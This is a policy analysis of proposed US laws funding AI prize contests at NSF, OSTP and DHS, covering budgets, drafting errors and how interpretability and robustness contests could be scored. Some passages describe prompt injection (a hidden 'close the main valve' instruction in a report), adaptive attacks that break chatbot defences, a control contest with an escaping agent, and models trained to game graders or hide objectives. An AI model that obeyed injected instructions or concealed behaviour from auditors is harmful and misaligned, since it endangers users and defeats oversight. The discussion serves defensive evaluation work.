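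Cancer research is a form of health research, so NSF could arguably meet all its obligations with the cancer contest alone. The smallest programme the bill allows would then award $10 million in prizes, none of it for AI safety.

The bill has a separate category for cybersecurity, which could cover a prize for secure software. Such a prize would fit into the bill somewhat more easily than one for interpretability, and DARPA has already shown how to judge a secure software competition.

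The sponsors have never presented this as mainly a safety bill. In its 2024 announcement, Cory Booker's office gave bias mitigation, content provenance and explainability as examples of problems with AI systems themselves. The equivalent sentence in its 2026 announcement drops explainability. Neither announcement mentions robustness or interpretability. The closest thing to a safety argument is Lieu's 2026 statement that American leadership in AI would help ensure "strong safeguards are built in as the technology evolves".

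Under the bill, an NSF director who cared about robustness could still offer $5 million in prize money for it in the first year without further approval from Congress. But another director could ignore the subject, and the bill gives advocates of safety prizes no way to object.

### What the $1 million minimum would cost

The U.S. Senate text of the bill requires a prize of at least $1 million "to each winner", but the sponsors' summary from Cory Booker's office describes at least $1 million "for each competition".

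If three teams tied in an NSF contest on robustness, the bill would require a prize of at least $1 million for each, or at least $3 million in total. Under the summary, the three could share $1 million, or about $333,000 each. For the cancer contest, three winners would cost $30 million under the bill and $10 million under the summary. The summary would have no legal force if the bill became law.

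The difference matters more in a contest with several stages, which the 2026 bill allows. NSF might want to give ten promising teams $100,000 each to build a prototype, but the bill doesn't say whether such a team is a "winner". If it is, the first stage would cost $10 million instead of $1 million, and NSF would have good reason to skip the early awards.

The top prizes in the AI Cyber Challenge would have easily met the minimum, but those in the FTC's voice cloning contest would not have. Small prizes like the FTC's suit written ideas and some AI safety work, such as finding new ways to trick a model or designing a better test. The minimum is well above the median federal prize, so the bill would rule out contests of the size agencies usually run.

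A high minimum also encourages NSF to name a single winner, which makes luck matter a great deal. A team with an excellent method could win nothing because of a hardware fault like those in the AI Cyber Challenge.

A high minimum stops NSF from spreading a small budget over dozens of little-noticed contests. A $1 million prize might persuade a university group to drop other work for a year, but it would hardly change the plans of a large AI company. A simple solution would be to require $1 million per competition, as the summary describes, and let NSF decide how to divide it.

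### The arguments for the bill

In the 2026 announcement, Cory Booker's office makes the usual point that the government pays only for success. It also argues that prizes attract people from many disciplines and draw attention to neglected problems. It cites as precedents the search in the 1700s for a way to measure longitude at sea, early aviation and self-driving cars.

These are good examples of prizes, but their results were easier to verify than AI safety is. A judge can check a ship's position or watch a car cross a finishing line, but can't directly observe that a model is safe. Even if a model resists 10,000 attacks in a test, the next one may still work. The precedents therefore support prizes for narrow goals, such as resisting a fixed set of attacks, better than they support a prize for safety in general.

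The sponsors have different reasons for wanting the programme. Rounds hopes for cures for many diseases. Obernolte wants the United States to stay ahead in AI research. Heinrich argues that too much private investment goes into tools that mainly produce harmful content or automate good jobs, so public prizes should direct some effort elsewhere. That argument is a reasonable case for government funding, but a weaker one for prizes in particular, because a grant could support the same work.

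Outside support came mostly from people who already favoured prizes. Ali Crawford, who co-wrote the CSET study that found prizes underused, endorsed the bill in both years in nearly the same words. Cory Booker's office also received endorsements in 2024 from Kumar Garg, a former adviser in President Obama's science office, and Beth Simone Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist. Noveck praised the bill for involving the public in designing the challenges.

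The bill has drawn little public criticism and no apparent organised opposition. Its more serious problems are probably its lack of funding and the state of the National Science Foundation, which would have to run the programme.

### Whether NSF could run the programme

NSF has enough money for a few prizes, if its leaders want them. In fiscal 2025 it operated at the 2024 funding level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration asked for $3.9 billion, but Congress provided $8.75 billion, 3.4% less than the year before (Cummings, 2026, *NSF Lands $8.75B as Congress Rejects Trump's Proposed 57% Slash*). A $10 million cancer prize would be about 0.1% of the 2026 budget.

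The money would still have to come from something else. Eos (2026) reported in June that NSF had expanded X-Labs, a new programme with no funding in that year's budget, while cutting basic science programmes. By then, NSF had made only about half as many awards as at the same point in the previous year. This suggests that NSF's leaders can fund a project they like even when Congress hasn't set money aside for it, although other researchers lose out.

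Staff are harder to find. NSF lost around a third of its employees in 2025, according to *Trump eliminates NSF advisory board* (Harvey, 2026). By February 2026 it had about 1,300. Physics Today's *FYI science policy news* (2026) quotes the agency's chief management officer calling that number "too low". Eos' *After restructuring, NSF wants to hire more staff but reduce solicitations* (2026) reports that the agency was asking the administration for permission to hire more people.

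The bill also suggests that NSF use rotators, scientists and engineers on temporary assignment to the agency, to develop the programme. This was sensible in 2024, since rotators bring recent expertise that permanent staff may lack. But in 2025 NSF planned to cut its temporary workforce, which includes the rotators, from 368 people to 70, according to E&E News' *NSF initiates more layoffs amid major agency shake-up*. The 2026 bill still includes the provision.

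NSF's leadership is also unsettled, and the bill leaves almost every decision to the director, from the choice of challenges to the size of the prizes. The last confirmed director resigned in April 2025. A year later the administration dismissed every member of the National Science Board, which oversees the agency. In December 2026 NSF's chief of staff, Brian Stone, was still performing the director's duties.

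The advisory committee may be a bigger problem, because the 2026 bill requires NSF to coordinate with it. The committee voted on draft recommendations for the incoming Trump administration in January 2025, according to Akin's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). It has shown little public sign of activity since. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a page last updated in July 2026, lists no upcoming meetings and gives an email address for requesting the members' names.

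The committee still seems to exist formally, since NIST invites nominations and a federal law requires the Secretary of Commerce to maintain it. But the administration has terminated or suspended more than 100 other advisory committees, according to NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026). If the committee doesn't meet, it can't do much coordinating, which would give a reluctant NSF an excuse for delay. The 2024 wording, which section 221 keeps, would avoid this problem by having NSF work with other agencies.

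Despite its troubles, NSF can still launch a large prize competition, and it doesn't need an act like this one to do so. On December 8, 2026, it announced Quantum+X, a three-year, $33 million contest for quantum computing algorithms that are useful in energy, biotechnology and finance, developed with eight industry partners.

An AI safety contest would probably be harder to run than Quantum+X, because somebody would have to build the test material, as the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge and TrojAI did. NSF funds research and doesn't run its own laboratories, so it would have to hire a contractor or rely on NIST and DARPA for this work. With that help it could probably manage one such contest, but a broad programme across 16 categories seems well beyond its present staff.

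### Left out of the June 2026 markup

The AI Grand Challenges Act had its best chance of progress on June 25, 2026, when the House Science Committee met to vote on AI legislation, but it was not among the ten bills the committee approved. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists those bills.

Two of the ten bills came from Obernolte. One would write into law NIST's AI testing and standards centre, CAISI, and the other would do the same for a shared computing resource for researchers. The other eight deal with AI education, AI literacy in schools, workforce training, model documentation, the reporting of AI flaws, the origin of digital content, federal data for training AI, and data centres' energy and water use.

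None of these bills appears to include a prize competition. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, described them one by one in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026) and mentioned no prizes. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* mentions none either. Both descriptions are short and could omit a minor provision, but nothing in them resembles the NSF programme.

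The committee seems to have left out the prize programme deliberately, or at least because it had other priorities. At least five other proposals in the American Leadership in AI Act had close counterparts among the ten bills: the testing centre, the computing resource, flaw reporting, NSF's education programmes and AI literacy in schools. Obernolte, who sponsored the prize bill, was busy with the testing centre. He proposed raising its authorization from $20 million to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount.

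A prize programme would compete for money with projects such as the testing centre. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026, the same as the bill's minimum for a single cancer prize. Someone who cares mainly about AI safety might reasonably prefer to give the next $10 million to the centre, which could also build the tests that a good safety prize would need.

The larger package is harder to pass than the standalone bill because it went to seven House committees instead of one. Splitting it up was probably the quickest way to pass any of it, but so far no separate bill for the prize section has advanced.

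In June 2026 the U.S. Senate bill still had only its two original co-sponsors and no recorded action since its introduction. H.R. 7434 was with the House Science Committee in September. There is no public sign that either bill has advanced since, and both expire on January 3, 2027.

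## Bills that would let the White House science office set the prize list

The AI Grand Challenges Act would leave almost every decision to NSF. Under the Future of AI Innovation Act, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would decide which AI problems deserve a prize, and other agencies would decide whether to pay for one. OSTP advises the President and coordinates research across the government, but it is a small policy office without a large research budget, so its list would probably lead to few prizes unless other agencies acted on it.

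Senators Maria Cantwell (D-WA) and Todd Young (R-IN) introduced the bill in April 2024 and again in February 2026. It would mainly give NIST's AI testing centre a basis in law, set up shared facilities for testing AI, and improve public data sets. The prize programme is a small part of the bill, in section 202 of both versions. Mike Rounds co-sponsored the 2024 version and introduced the NSF bill 13 days later, so he evidently didn't see the two as competing.

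### What the Senate committee changed

The Senate Commerce Committee replaced the original text of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178) with a substitute. The original prize section would have given OSTP a year to publish its list of priorities. Every agency on the government's interagency AI committee would then have had to fund at least one project that fitted the list, alone or with other agencies, if it had the money. Agencies would have had to announce at least three projects within a year of the list's publication. A project could be a purchase or an ordinary research programme, so even this version didn't guarantee a prize.

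The substitute turned the duty to fund projects into permission, and the 2026 version kept it that way:

| | Original, April 2024 | Committee substitute, December 2024 | S. 3952, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would fund projects | Every agency on the interagency AI committee | Commerce, Transportation and NSF | Commerce, Transportation and NSF |
| Is funding a project required? | Yes, if money is available | No | No |
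| Minimum number of projects | Three | None | None |
| Suggested priorities | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Published targets and metrics | Not required | Required | Required |
| Studies of whether prizes work | None | Two | Two |
| End date | None | Five years after enactment | Five years after enactment |

The committee also added much of what a prize programme needs, such as success metrics, rules on judging and reports to Congress. These parts are so similar to the AI Grand Challenges Act that the committee probably took them from there. The committee didn't combine the two texts very carefully. The substitute says OSTP "may" set up a prize programme, but the next paragraph calls the programme "required". The 2026 version repeats the contradiction.

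The original bill mentioned "safety and controls" and ways to prove where digital content came from, but not interpretability. The substitute added interpretability to the list but removed every agency's duty to spend money on anything listed.

The sponsors hoped to attach the bill to legislation that Congress had to pass, but it didn't make it into the annual defence act, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The committee formally reported the bill on December 18, 2024, about two weeks before it expired at the end of that Congress.

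### From the priority list to a contest

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) would require OSTP to draw up a list of priorities, in consultation with industry, civil society and academia, and to review it every year. The bill suggests 14 priorities, but OSTP could ignore any of them or add its own.

OSTP, NIST, DARPA, any other agencies that OSTP considers relevant and the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee must then each "identify and select" specific challenges. OSTP must also ask the public for ideas. The bill doesn't say how many challenges each body may select or who decides if they disagree. The advisory committee has shown little sign of activity since early 2025. Young and Cantwell created it through an earlier law and based parts of this bill on its reports, according to the Office of Senator Young (2026).

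OSTP then writes a problem statement for every priority and every selected challenge, with targets, success metrics and validation protocols. It must publish these on Challenge.gov "or successor website". Because Challenge.gov has closed, that wording makes the bill easier to carry out than the NSF bill, which names only Challenge.gov.

For example, OSTP might list interpretability as a priority, and NIST might propose a challenge in which it trains 100 models, plants a secret rule in each, and asks entrants to recover the rules by examining the models' internal workings. OSTP could set a target of 90 correct rules with no more than five false claims. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, would then decide whether to pay for the contest. If it declined, NSF or the Transportation Department could fund it instead, but none of the three would have to.

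Writing all these problem statements could waste a lot of effort. If OSTP adopted every suggestion on the list, it would have to produce at least 14 statements, including one for a priority as broad as "artificial intelligence for science applications", whether or not an agency planned to run a contest. It would make more sense to find a willing agency first and then write the metrics with its staff.

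Commerce is a sensible choice of funder because NIST has experience testing AI models, including those in TrojAI. Transportation is a less obvious choice, though it could use prizes for AI in shipping, which is also on the list. DARPA helps select challenges, but the bill does not authorize it to fund them. It could still run one under its existing prize authority.

The three agencies also have prize authority, so the bill mostly permits what they can already do. Even that permission is "subject to the availability of amounts appropriated for this purpose", and Section 202 authorizes no specific sum. It also sets no minimum prize, which is an advantage over the NSF bill because an agency could offer $50,000 for a clever new test. But in practice the main new duties fall on OSTP and the government's auditors, not on the agencies with research money.

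Still, a White House list could influence agencies that have no legal duty to follow it. Agency heads serve the President, and a priority with a published metric is easier to fund than a vague interest in safer AI. The list's influence would depend heavily on how much the administration in office cared about it.

### Buying a solution instead of awarding a prize

The agencies could also respond to the list with a "challenge-based acquisition", in which an agency describes a problem, lets companies demonstrate their solutions, and buys from whichever performs best. An ordinary purchase is more likely to start with detailed specifications and written proposals.

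For example, the Transportation Department might depend on a program written decades ago in a language that few people still know. The department could give five companies the same section of code and ask each to translate it with AI. It would then run the old and new versions on the same inputs, check the results by hand, and hire the company with the best translation to translate the rest.

The department would get software it could use. A prize doesn't ensure this unless the agency also negotiates a licence or, like the Army, offers winners the chance of a contract.

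The drawback is that this method works best for things the government wants to buy, such as code modernisation or a filter for a chatbot that federal employees use. It is less suitable for basic research on interpretability, where the result might be a paper that every AI company can read. Federal contracting rules may also deter university groups that would enter a contest.

The bill also allows "other research and development investments" that fit the list, which would include grants. An agency could therefore follow OSTP's priorities for five years without holding a contest.

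### The US-only rules and the five-year limit

The bill repeats section 24's US-only limits on who can win and also requires all research for a contest to take place in the United States. An American company with a laboratory in London would have to keep its London staff from working on its entry, and the agency would need a way to verify that it had.

This rule could exclude strong teams. Team Atlanta and Theori, two of the three winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, both included researchers from South Korea. Under S. 3952, any who were based there would have had to travel to the United States to do the work. A method for making AI models safer is useful to Americans even if it was developed abroad, though the sponsors' aim of keeping the benefits at home is understandable.

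The head of the funding agency must also ensure that each contest helps US industry and the country's economic competitiveness. A safety prize could pass this test, since customers are more likely to buy AI products they trust. A prize for exposing dangerous flaws in American companies' models would be harder to justify, even though the companies would benefit from fixing those flaws.

The programme would end five years after enactment. OSTP could take up to a year to set it up, leaving time for about two consecutive contests the length of the AI Cyber Challenge, which took two years from launch to final. The bill has no provision for a contest still running when the programme ends, but agencies would keep their section 24 authority and could presumably use it to finish the contest.

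### Safety and security on the optional list

Five of the 14 suggested priorities are mainly about safety or security:

- explaining AI systems, including "mechanistic interpretability", which means working out the computations inside a model;
- a fundamental understanding of AI, with interpretability, control, steerability and robustness against foreign adversaries as examples;
- protecting AI systems and algorithms, with robustness and security from foreign adversaries again mentioned;
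- modernising old code in government agencies and critical infrastructure;
- preventing people from misusing AI for malicious purposes.

The other nine are mostly commercial or scientific. They cover computer chips, new computing methods, manufacturing, particular industries (such as shipping), border security, AI for science, energy use, wireless networks and automated laboratories. "Safety and controls" and content provenance also appear as examples under computing methods, alongside topics such as new materials and modelling a single cell.

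The second and fifth safety items are new in 2026. Young's office says the new version reflects priorities in President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which probably explains the emphasis on control and foreign adversaries. The 2026 bill also adopts the administration's new name for the testing centre, replacing "AI Safety Institute" with "Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation".

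Some of the safety items would work better as contests than others. Code modernisation is probably the easiest to judge, because organisers can compare what the old and new programs do. Organisers would still need people to check the results by hand, as in the AI Cyber Challenge. Misuse prevention is also fairly easy to score.

Control and steerability are harder to test in a contest, and the bill defines neither. Steerability usually means how reliably people can direct a model's behaviour, and control means keeping an AI system from causing harm even if it acts against its operators' wishes. In a control contest, a team could defend a network against an AI agent instructed to break out of it. But future agents might be more capable or persistent, so a win would be only modest evidence that the defence would work against them.

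The item on fundamental understanding seems least suited to a prize. Its goal is "new and transformative paradigms", but the programme is supposed to reward progress on "specific, well-defined, and measurable challenges". Organisers probably could not specify in advance how to measure a paradigm that is really new. Grants are a better way to pay for this kind of research, and the bill allows them.

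The phrase "robustness against foreign adversaries" is oddly narrow. A defence that stops a foreign intelligence agency from tricking a model should also stop a domestic criminal, and a judge has no reason to score the two attacks differently. The wording may help the item win support in Congress, and it would do little harm if the organisers interpreted it broadly.

S. 3952 describes the safety problems in more detail than the NSF bill does but guarantees no more money for them. OSTP could also drop all five items in any annual review.

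### Would the studies show whether prizes work?

The bill requires two studies by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The studies may be the most useful part of section 202, because little is known about whether federal prizes spur innovation.

In one study, GAO would examine prize competitions under existing laws. It would have to consider whether the winning technology would have appeared without the prize, whether the prize made it appear sooner, and whether the prize was cost-effective. It would also consider whether a grant or contract could have produced something similar, and how to measure a prize's success in the short and long term. Agencies rarely answer these questions in their own reports, where they mostly count contests, entrants and dollars.

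The most important and hardest question is what would have happened without the prize. The AI Cyber Challenge's finalists built impressive tools, but general-purpose AI also became much better at repairing software during the contest. GAO would have to estimate how much of the progress was due to the prize. It could compare winners with teams that narrowly missed the money, or ask entrants what they would otherwise have worked on, but neither method is very reliable.

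The other study would examine the new AI prizes and compare them with older ones, but it would be due too early. The bill gives OSTP a year to set up the programme but requires GAO to report on its prizes within 180 days of enactment. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the report would be due by June 30, while OSTP could wait until the end of the year to start the programme. GAO would have nothing to study unless OSTP or an agency moved very quickly, and even then almost no contest would have finished.

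The report's deadline of 180 days after enactment is probably a drafting mistake. The bill sets no deadline for the study, and it requires a briefing for Congress within a year after GAO completes the study. The drafters may have meant to count the 180 days from the study's completion. The same provision refers to section 5108 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, although the bill puts the prizes in section 5107. The 180-day deadline and the reference to section 5108 were both already in the 2024 substitute.

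A House draft from June 2026 corrects both of them:

| Deadline, counted from enactment | S. 3952 | House draft |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP sets up the prize programme | 1 year, but optional | 1 year |
| GAO completes its study of existing prizes | 1 year | 1 year |
| GAO reports on existing prizes | 540 days | 18 months |
| GAO completes its study of the new prizes | None | 3 years |
| GAO reports on the new prizes | 180 days | 42 months |
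| Prize programme ends | 5 years | 5 years |

The House schedule is much better but still tight. If OSTP launched a two-year contest at the end of the first year, the winner would be known just as GAO's study was due. GAO could report on how the contest went and what it cost, but not on whether anybody used the winning entry. That would require another study a few years later, which neither text mandates.

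### The Great American AI Act draft

The House draft is section 422 of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a large discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, who also co-sponsors the NSF bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It has the same safety and security items as S. 3952, and including them is still optional.

The main difference is that OSTP "shall" set up the programme. Commerce, Transportation and NSF may support its priorities through challenge-based acquisitions and other research spending, but the draft no longer lists prizes among their options. This makes OSTP clearly responsible for the contests, but the section gives it no money to run them, so it would have to find donors or persuade an agency to contribute.

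Several smaller changes are improvements. OSTP would have to publish metrics only for priorities that will have a contest, which avoids wasted work on the others. The advisory committee would no longer select challenges. The rule that all research take place in the United States would apply to the agencies' purchases and other investments but not to OSTP's prizes, which would follow the ordinary section 24 rules.

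The draft also defines two terms that S. 3952 leaves open. Its definition of interpretability includes how well people can find the causes of harmful or deceptive behaviour. Its definition of adversarial robustness requires a model to remain reliable, secure and private under attack, so a model that refuses everything would not qualify. However, the list of priorities uses the phrase "robustness against foreign adversaries" instead of the defined term.

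Two other sections of the draft are relevant to prizes and secure software. Section 253 covers a forecasting prize competition about the labour market, not AI safety. It is in the part on workers, after a section on employment forecasts for jobs that AI is likely to affect.

Section 311, in the part on cybersecurity, supports the maintainers of critical open-source software. This could complement a prize like the AI Cyber Challenge, because volunteers still have to read the patches that its tools produce. Paying a maintainer for a few hours a week might well help a neglected program more than another tool that reports problems with it.

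Either of two disputes that have little to do with prizes could stop the whole package, including the prize section. One is over the draft's three-year override of state AI laws, which Kelley (2026) describes in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The other is over safety, as one safety group argued that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

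Obernolte and Trahan released the draft on June 4, and it was still a draft when Roll Call covered the House Science Committee's AI markup three weeks later. In July, part of it became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). There is no public sign that anyone has introduced the full draft.

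### H.R. 9506 and the status of the Senate bill

On June 29, 2026, Nick Begich, an Alaska Republican, introduced H.R. 9506, which would require OSTP to set up an AI prize programme. The bill's official title, which begins *To amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), mentions "a prize competition program relating to artificial intelligence" but not safety or security. There is no good evidence that the bill specifically targets either.

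H.R. 9506 may be section 422 of the House draft as a separate bill. It appeared less than four weeks after the draft's release and would amend the same law. Like the draft, it would require a programme, whereas the Senate bill only permits one. If it is the same proposal, OSTP could choose from subjects that include interpretability, control and misuse prevention, but it would not have to choose any of those three.

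H.R. 9506 missed the House Science Committee's AI markup by four days. In early July it had two Republican sponsors and no Democratic ones, according to LegiScan's *To amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2026). The committee met again on July 21 but took up three other bills, according to its *Full Committee Markup of H.R. 3168, H.R. 8437, and H.R. 9326* (2026). H.R. 9506 doesn't appear to have advanced since.

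S. 3952 has made little more progress, despite having two sponsors from each party. According to Modern Action, it was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in late August, and its latest recorded action was an order for a "star print", a corrected reprint of the text. There is no public sign of a committee vote since then. Unless Congress acts in the last weeks of the session, both bills will expire on January 3, 2027.

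## The bill for two homeland security prizes on interpretability and robustness

The Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act would require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to hold at least one prize competition on interpretability and at least one on adversarial robustness. The NSF and OSTP bills don't guarantee any prize for AI safety. Senators Maggie Hassan (D-NH) and Jim Banks (R-IN) introduced the act as S. 3336 on December 3, 2025. It is clear about its two subjects but authorizes little money and gives DHS only loose guidance on how to pick a winner.

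### What DHS would have to do

The U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* defines interpretability as the degree to which people can accurately understand how a model considers inputs and makes decisions, and how its outputs change when its inputs do. It defines adversarial robustness as the degree to which a model resists attacks that would make it produce incorrect, restricted or harmful outputs, "while maintaining integrity, reliability, and privacy".

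Section 24 would give DHS 270 days from enactment to start both contests. If the President signed the bill on January 2, 2027, the deadline would be September 29. As with the NSF bill, the deadline would have little effect until DHS had the prize money.

The two contests differ in these ways:

| | Interpretability | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science in a way relevant to commercially available or widely used AI products | Develop capable models that resist attack in at least one high-impact, high-risk use |
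| Suggested phases | Frameworks, interpretable models, basic research | Frameworks, models, red-teaming |
| What the judging criteria must take into account | Broadly applicable principles, practical value in high-risk uses, likelihood of creating standards | Broadly applicable principles, practical value in reducing attacks in high-risk uses |

Red-teaming means simulating real attacks on an AI system to find its flaws. All the phases are optional, and DHS could open each one to the same entrants or to different ones. One group could therefore submit models while another competed for separate prize money by trying to break them.

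For both contests, DHS must consult the Secretary of Commerce, NIST, the National Cyber Director, NSF and any US AI industry experts it considers relevant. For the robustness contest, it must also consult agencies familiar with the chosen use, such as the Transportation Department for self-driving trucks. The list doesn't name DARPA, although DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge.

Using industry experts as advisers could create conflicts of interest. Section 24 bars judges with a financial interest in an entrant, but the bill has no similar rule for advisers, so a company's staff could help write the criteria for a contest that the company then entered. DHS could reduce this risk by publishing draft criteria and asking for comments.

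DHS could also hire an outside administrator to design and run the contests. It would have to report to Congress within 180 days after "the first prize competition concludes". If the robustness contest ended a year before the interpretability contest, the report would be due while the interpretability contest was still running, and the bill doesn't require a second report.

### Scoring the robustness contest

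Robustness is easier to score than interpretability, because attackers can test the entries. Suppose DHS chose AI assistants that read maintenance reports and order repairs for water utilities. An attacker might hide an instruction such as "close the main valve" in a report, and the assistant might obey it.

Eight finalists would each submit an assistant, and ten red-teamers would each spend 40 hours attacking every assistant. Judges would count the successful attacks and check how many of 1,000 ordinary reports each assistant handled correctly.

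People could still game this contest in several ways:

- A team could train its assistant to block published attacks and do nothing about new ones. The red-teamers would therefore have to invent attacks after entries closed.
- If DHS paid red-teamers for each success, they would concentrate on the weakest assistant, and the others would look safe because hardly anyone had tried to break them. Giving each assistant the same number of hours avoids this.
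- A red-teamer with a friend on one of the teams could hold back a good attack. DHS could hide the teams' names, though a red-teamer might still recognise a friend's work.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published chatbot defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported success rates near zero. A contest that used a fixed list of attacks could easily give its top prize to a defence that a determined attacker would break.

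A perfect score against skilled attackers would still be limited evidence. If 1,000 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 0.3% (a 95% upper limit, estimated by the usual rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of trials). At that rate, someone who tried 10,000 times would succeed about 30 times. The calculation assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test, but real attackers will look for ones that don't.

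So a usable metric exists, but it measures resistance to particular attackers with a particular amount of time. The bill doesn't require DHS to use this metric, so DHS could skip red-teaming and have a panel read written proposals, as the FTC did in its voice cloning contest. An amendment making the red-teaming phase mandatory would be short and probably valuable.

### Scoring the interpretability contest

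All three considerations for the interpretability contest need judgement, some more than others. Organisers could partly test whether a method applies broadly by trying it on a model the entrants had never seen. A panel that includes people who would use the method, such as hospital or airport staff, could reasonably judge its practical value.

The likelihood of creating a standard is a poor criterion because judges must forecast what government and industry will adopt, perhaps years later. The criterion also favours entrants who already have influence, since a mediocre method from a large AI company is more likely to become a standard than a better one from two graduate students.

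The bill's definition of interpretability suggests a more objective test. Suppose a model picks shipping containers for customs inspection, and each team writes a two-page explanation of how the model chooses. Volunteers who have never used the model read a team's explanation, then predict how the model's decisions on 500 containers would change if one detail were different, such as the port of departure. A second group makes the same predictions without an explanation. If that group gets 60% right and the readers get 85% right, the explanation scores 25 points.

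A team could do well on this test without looking inside the model by running it thousands of times, fitting a simple rule to the results, and submitting that rule. The volunteers' predictions would mostly be correct, but the rule might miss rare and dangerous behavior, such as passing any container whose paperwork includes a certain phrase.

This kind of hidden behaviour is a major reason for wanting interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* repeats a comparison between interpretability and an MRI scan, which is especially valuable when it finds a tumour that hasn't caused symptoms yet.

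DHS could therefore plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask the teams to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to give answers that it predicted automated graders would rate highly, even when the answers were bad, and asked four teams to find the problem. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth failed; it could send the model questions but couldn't inspect its internal numbers or training data.

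However, finding a planted behaviour doesn't prove that a team understands how the model works. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them with various tools. The agent did best with tools for questioning the model in many different ways, not with tools for examining its internals. A team could probably win an interpretability prize built on such models just by questioning them skilfully.

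DHS could make this harder by asking each team to identify the part of the model that causes the behaviour, and then switching that part off. If the behaviour stopped and the rest of the model still worked normally, the team would have good evidence for its explanation. Judges would also have to deduct points for false claims, because otherwise a team could list 50 possible behaviours and hope that one was right.

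These tests could rank entries on narrow questions, but they couldn't show that an explanation of a large model was complete. The organisers would know which behaviour they had planted, but not everything else the model had learned in training. They might sensibly use the tests to choose finalists, leave the final decision to a panel, and publish the criteria for both in advance.

### What $10 million would buy

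The bill authorizes $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, an average of $2 million a year to cover two contests, their administration and the report to Congress. Fiscal 2026 is already over, so if Congress passed the bill now and later provided the full sum, the average over the remaining four years would be $2.5 million a year.

The bill also has a small drafting error. It authorizes the money to carry out "this section", but that section contains only the authorization. The sponsors presumably meant "this Act".

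Other federal prizes range from much smaller to much larger. DARPA's *Bio Attribution Challenge* (2026), a contest for algorithms, offered $180,000. A federal prize for drugs that each work against several related viruses totals $150 million, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026). Nine teams each received $2.5 million in its opening stage. That $22.5 million is more than twice what S. 3336 authorizes for both AI contests over five years.

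A rough budget shows what DHS could afford. Suppose it spent half the money on the robustness contest for water utilities:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3,200 hours at $150 an hour | $480,000 |
| Computing | $135,000 for each of eight finalists | $1,080,000 |
| Administration | 15% of the budget | $750,000 |
| Prizes | What remains | $2,690,000 |

The computing figure is what each finalist could spend on cloud computing and AI models in the AI Cyber Challenge's final, and the other figures are guesses. On these assumptions, $10 million would pay for one respectable contest of each kind, but not for a new pair every year.

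Access to large models would be a tighter limit. Renting a server with eight high-end AI chips at an assumed $20 an hour costs about $14,600 a month, so $135,000 would last a team about nine months. That is enough to study or adapt an existing model, but training a leading model from scratch costs far more than the bill's entire budget. In practice, nearly all outside teams in the robustness contest would have to start from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters.

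The same problem is worse for the interpretability contest. Outsiders can send questions to the leading commercial models but usually can't examine their internals. Open-weight models are widely used, so they satisfy the bill's wording, but a method that works on them might not work on larger closed models. An AI company could offer entrants special access to its models, but its own researchers would still know the models far better than anyone else, and the company would have a say in which flaws outsiders could look for.

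In *Prize Competitions for R&D*, Fortune and Lewis draw on their experience with a DHS contest to argue that an entry must be worth more to a team than it costs to produce. They also point out that follow-on work and the chance to help with an important problem can attract entrants. A one-in-eight chance at $1.5 million is worth $187,500 on average, roughly the cost of one skilled researcher for a year. That might attract a university group already working on the subject, but it wouldn't persuade many companies to change their plans.

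### Homeland Security's record with prizes

DHS has run several contests that are relevant here, with judging methods that range from automatic scoring to expert opinion.

Fortune and Lewis describe the Passenger Screening Algorithm Challenge, a contest for software that spots hidden objects in airport body scans. It attracted 11,510 entrants, who made 508 submissions in the first round and 149 in the second. DHS went from announcement to scoring in six months, and the best software exceeded the organisers' expectations. Fortune was a DHS programme manager, so this isn't an independent assessment, but the number of entrants shows that DHS can attract people beyond its usual contractors.

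Its live leaderboard, one of its most popular features, would need changing for AI security. Seeing their scores let entrants try out ideas easily, but in a robustness contest, frequent feedback would also help teams tune their models to the secret attacks. DHS could run the leaderboard on practice attacks and save new ones for the final.

For the $1.55 million Opioid Detection Challenge, teams built machines to find drugs in international mail. Eight finalists received $100,000 each. Their prototypes then went through laboratory testing and a live test, according to the White House. A panel of experts awarded $500,000 to the winner and $250,000 to the runner-up. Combining measured tests with expert judgement would suit both AI contests.

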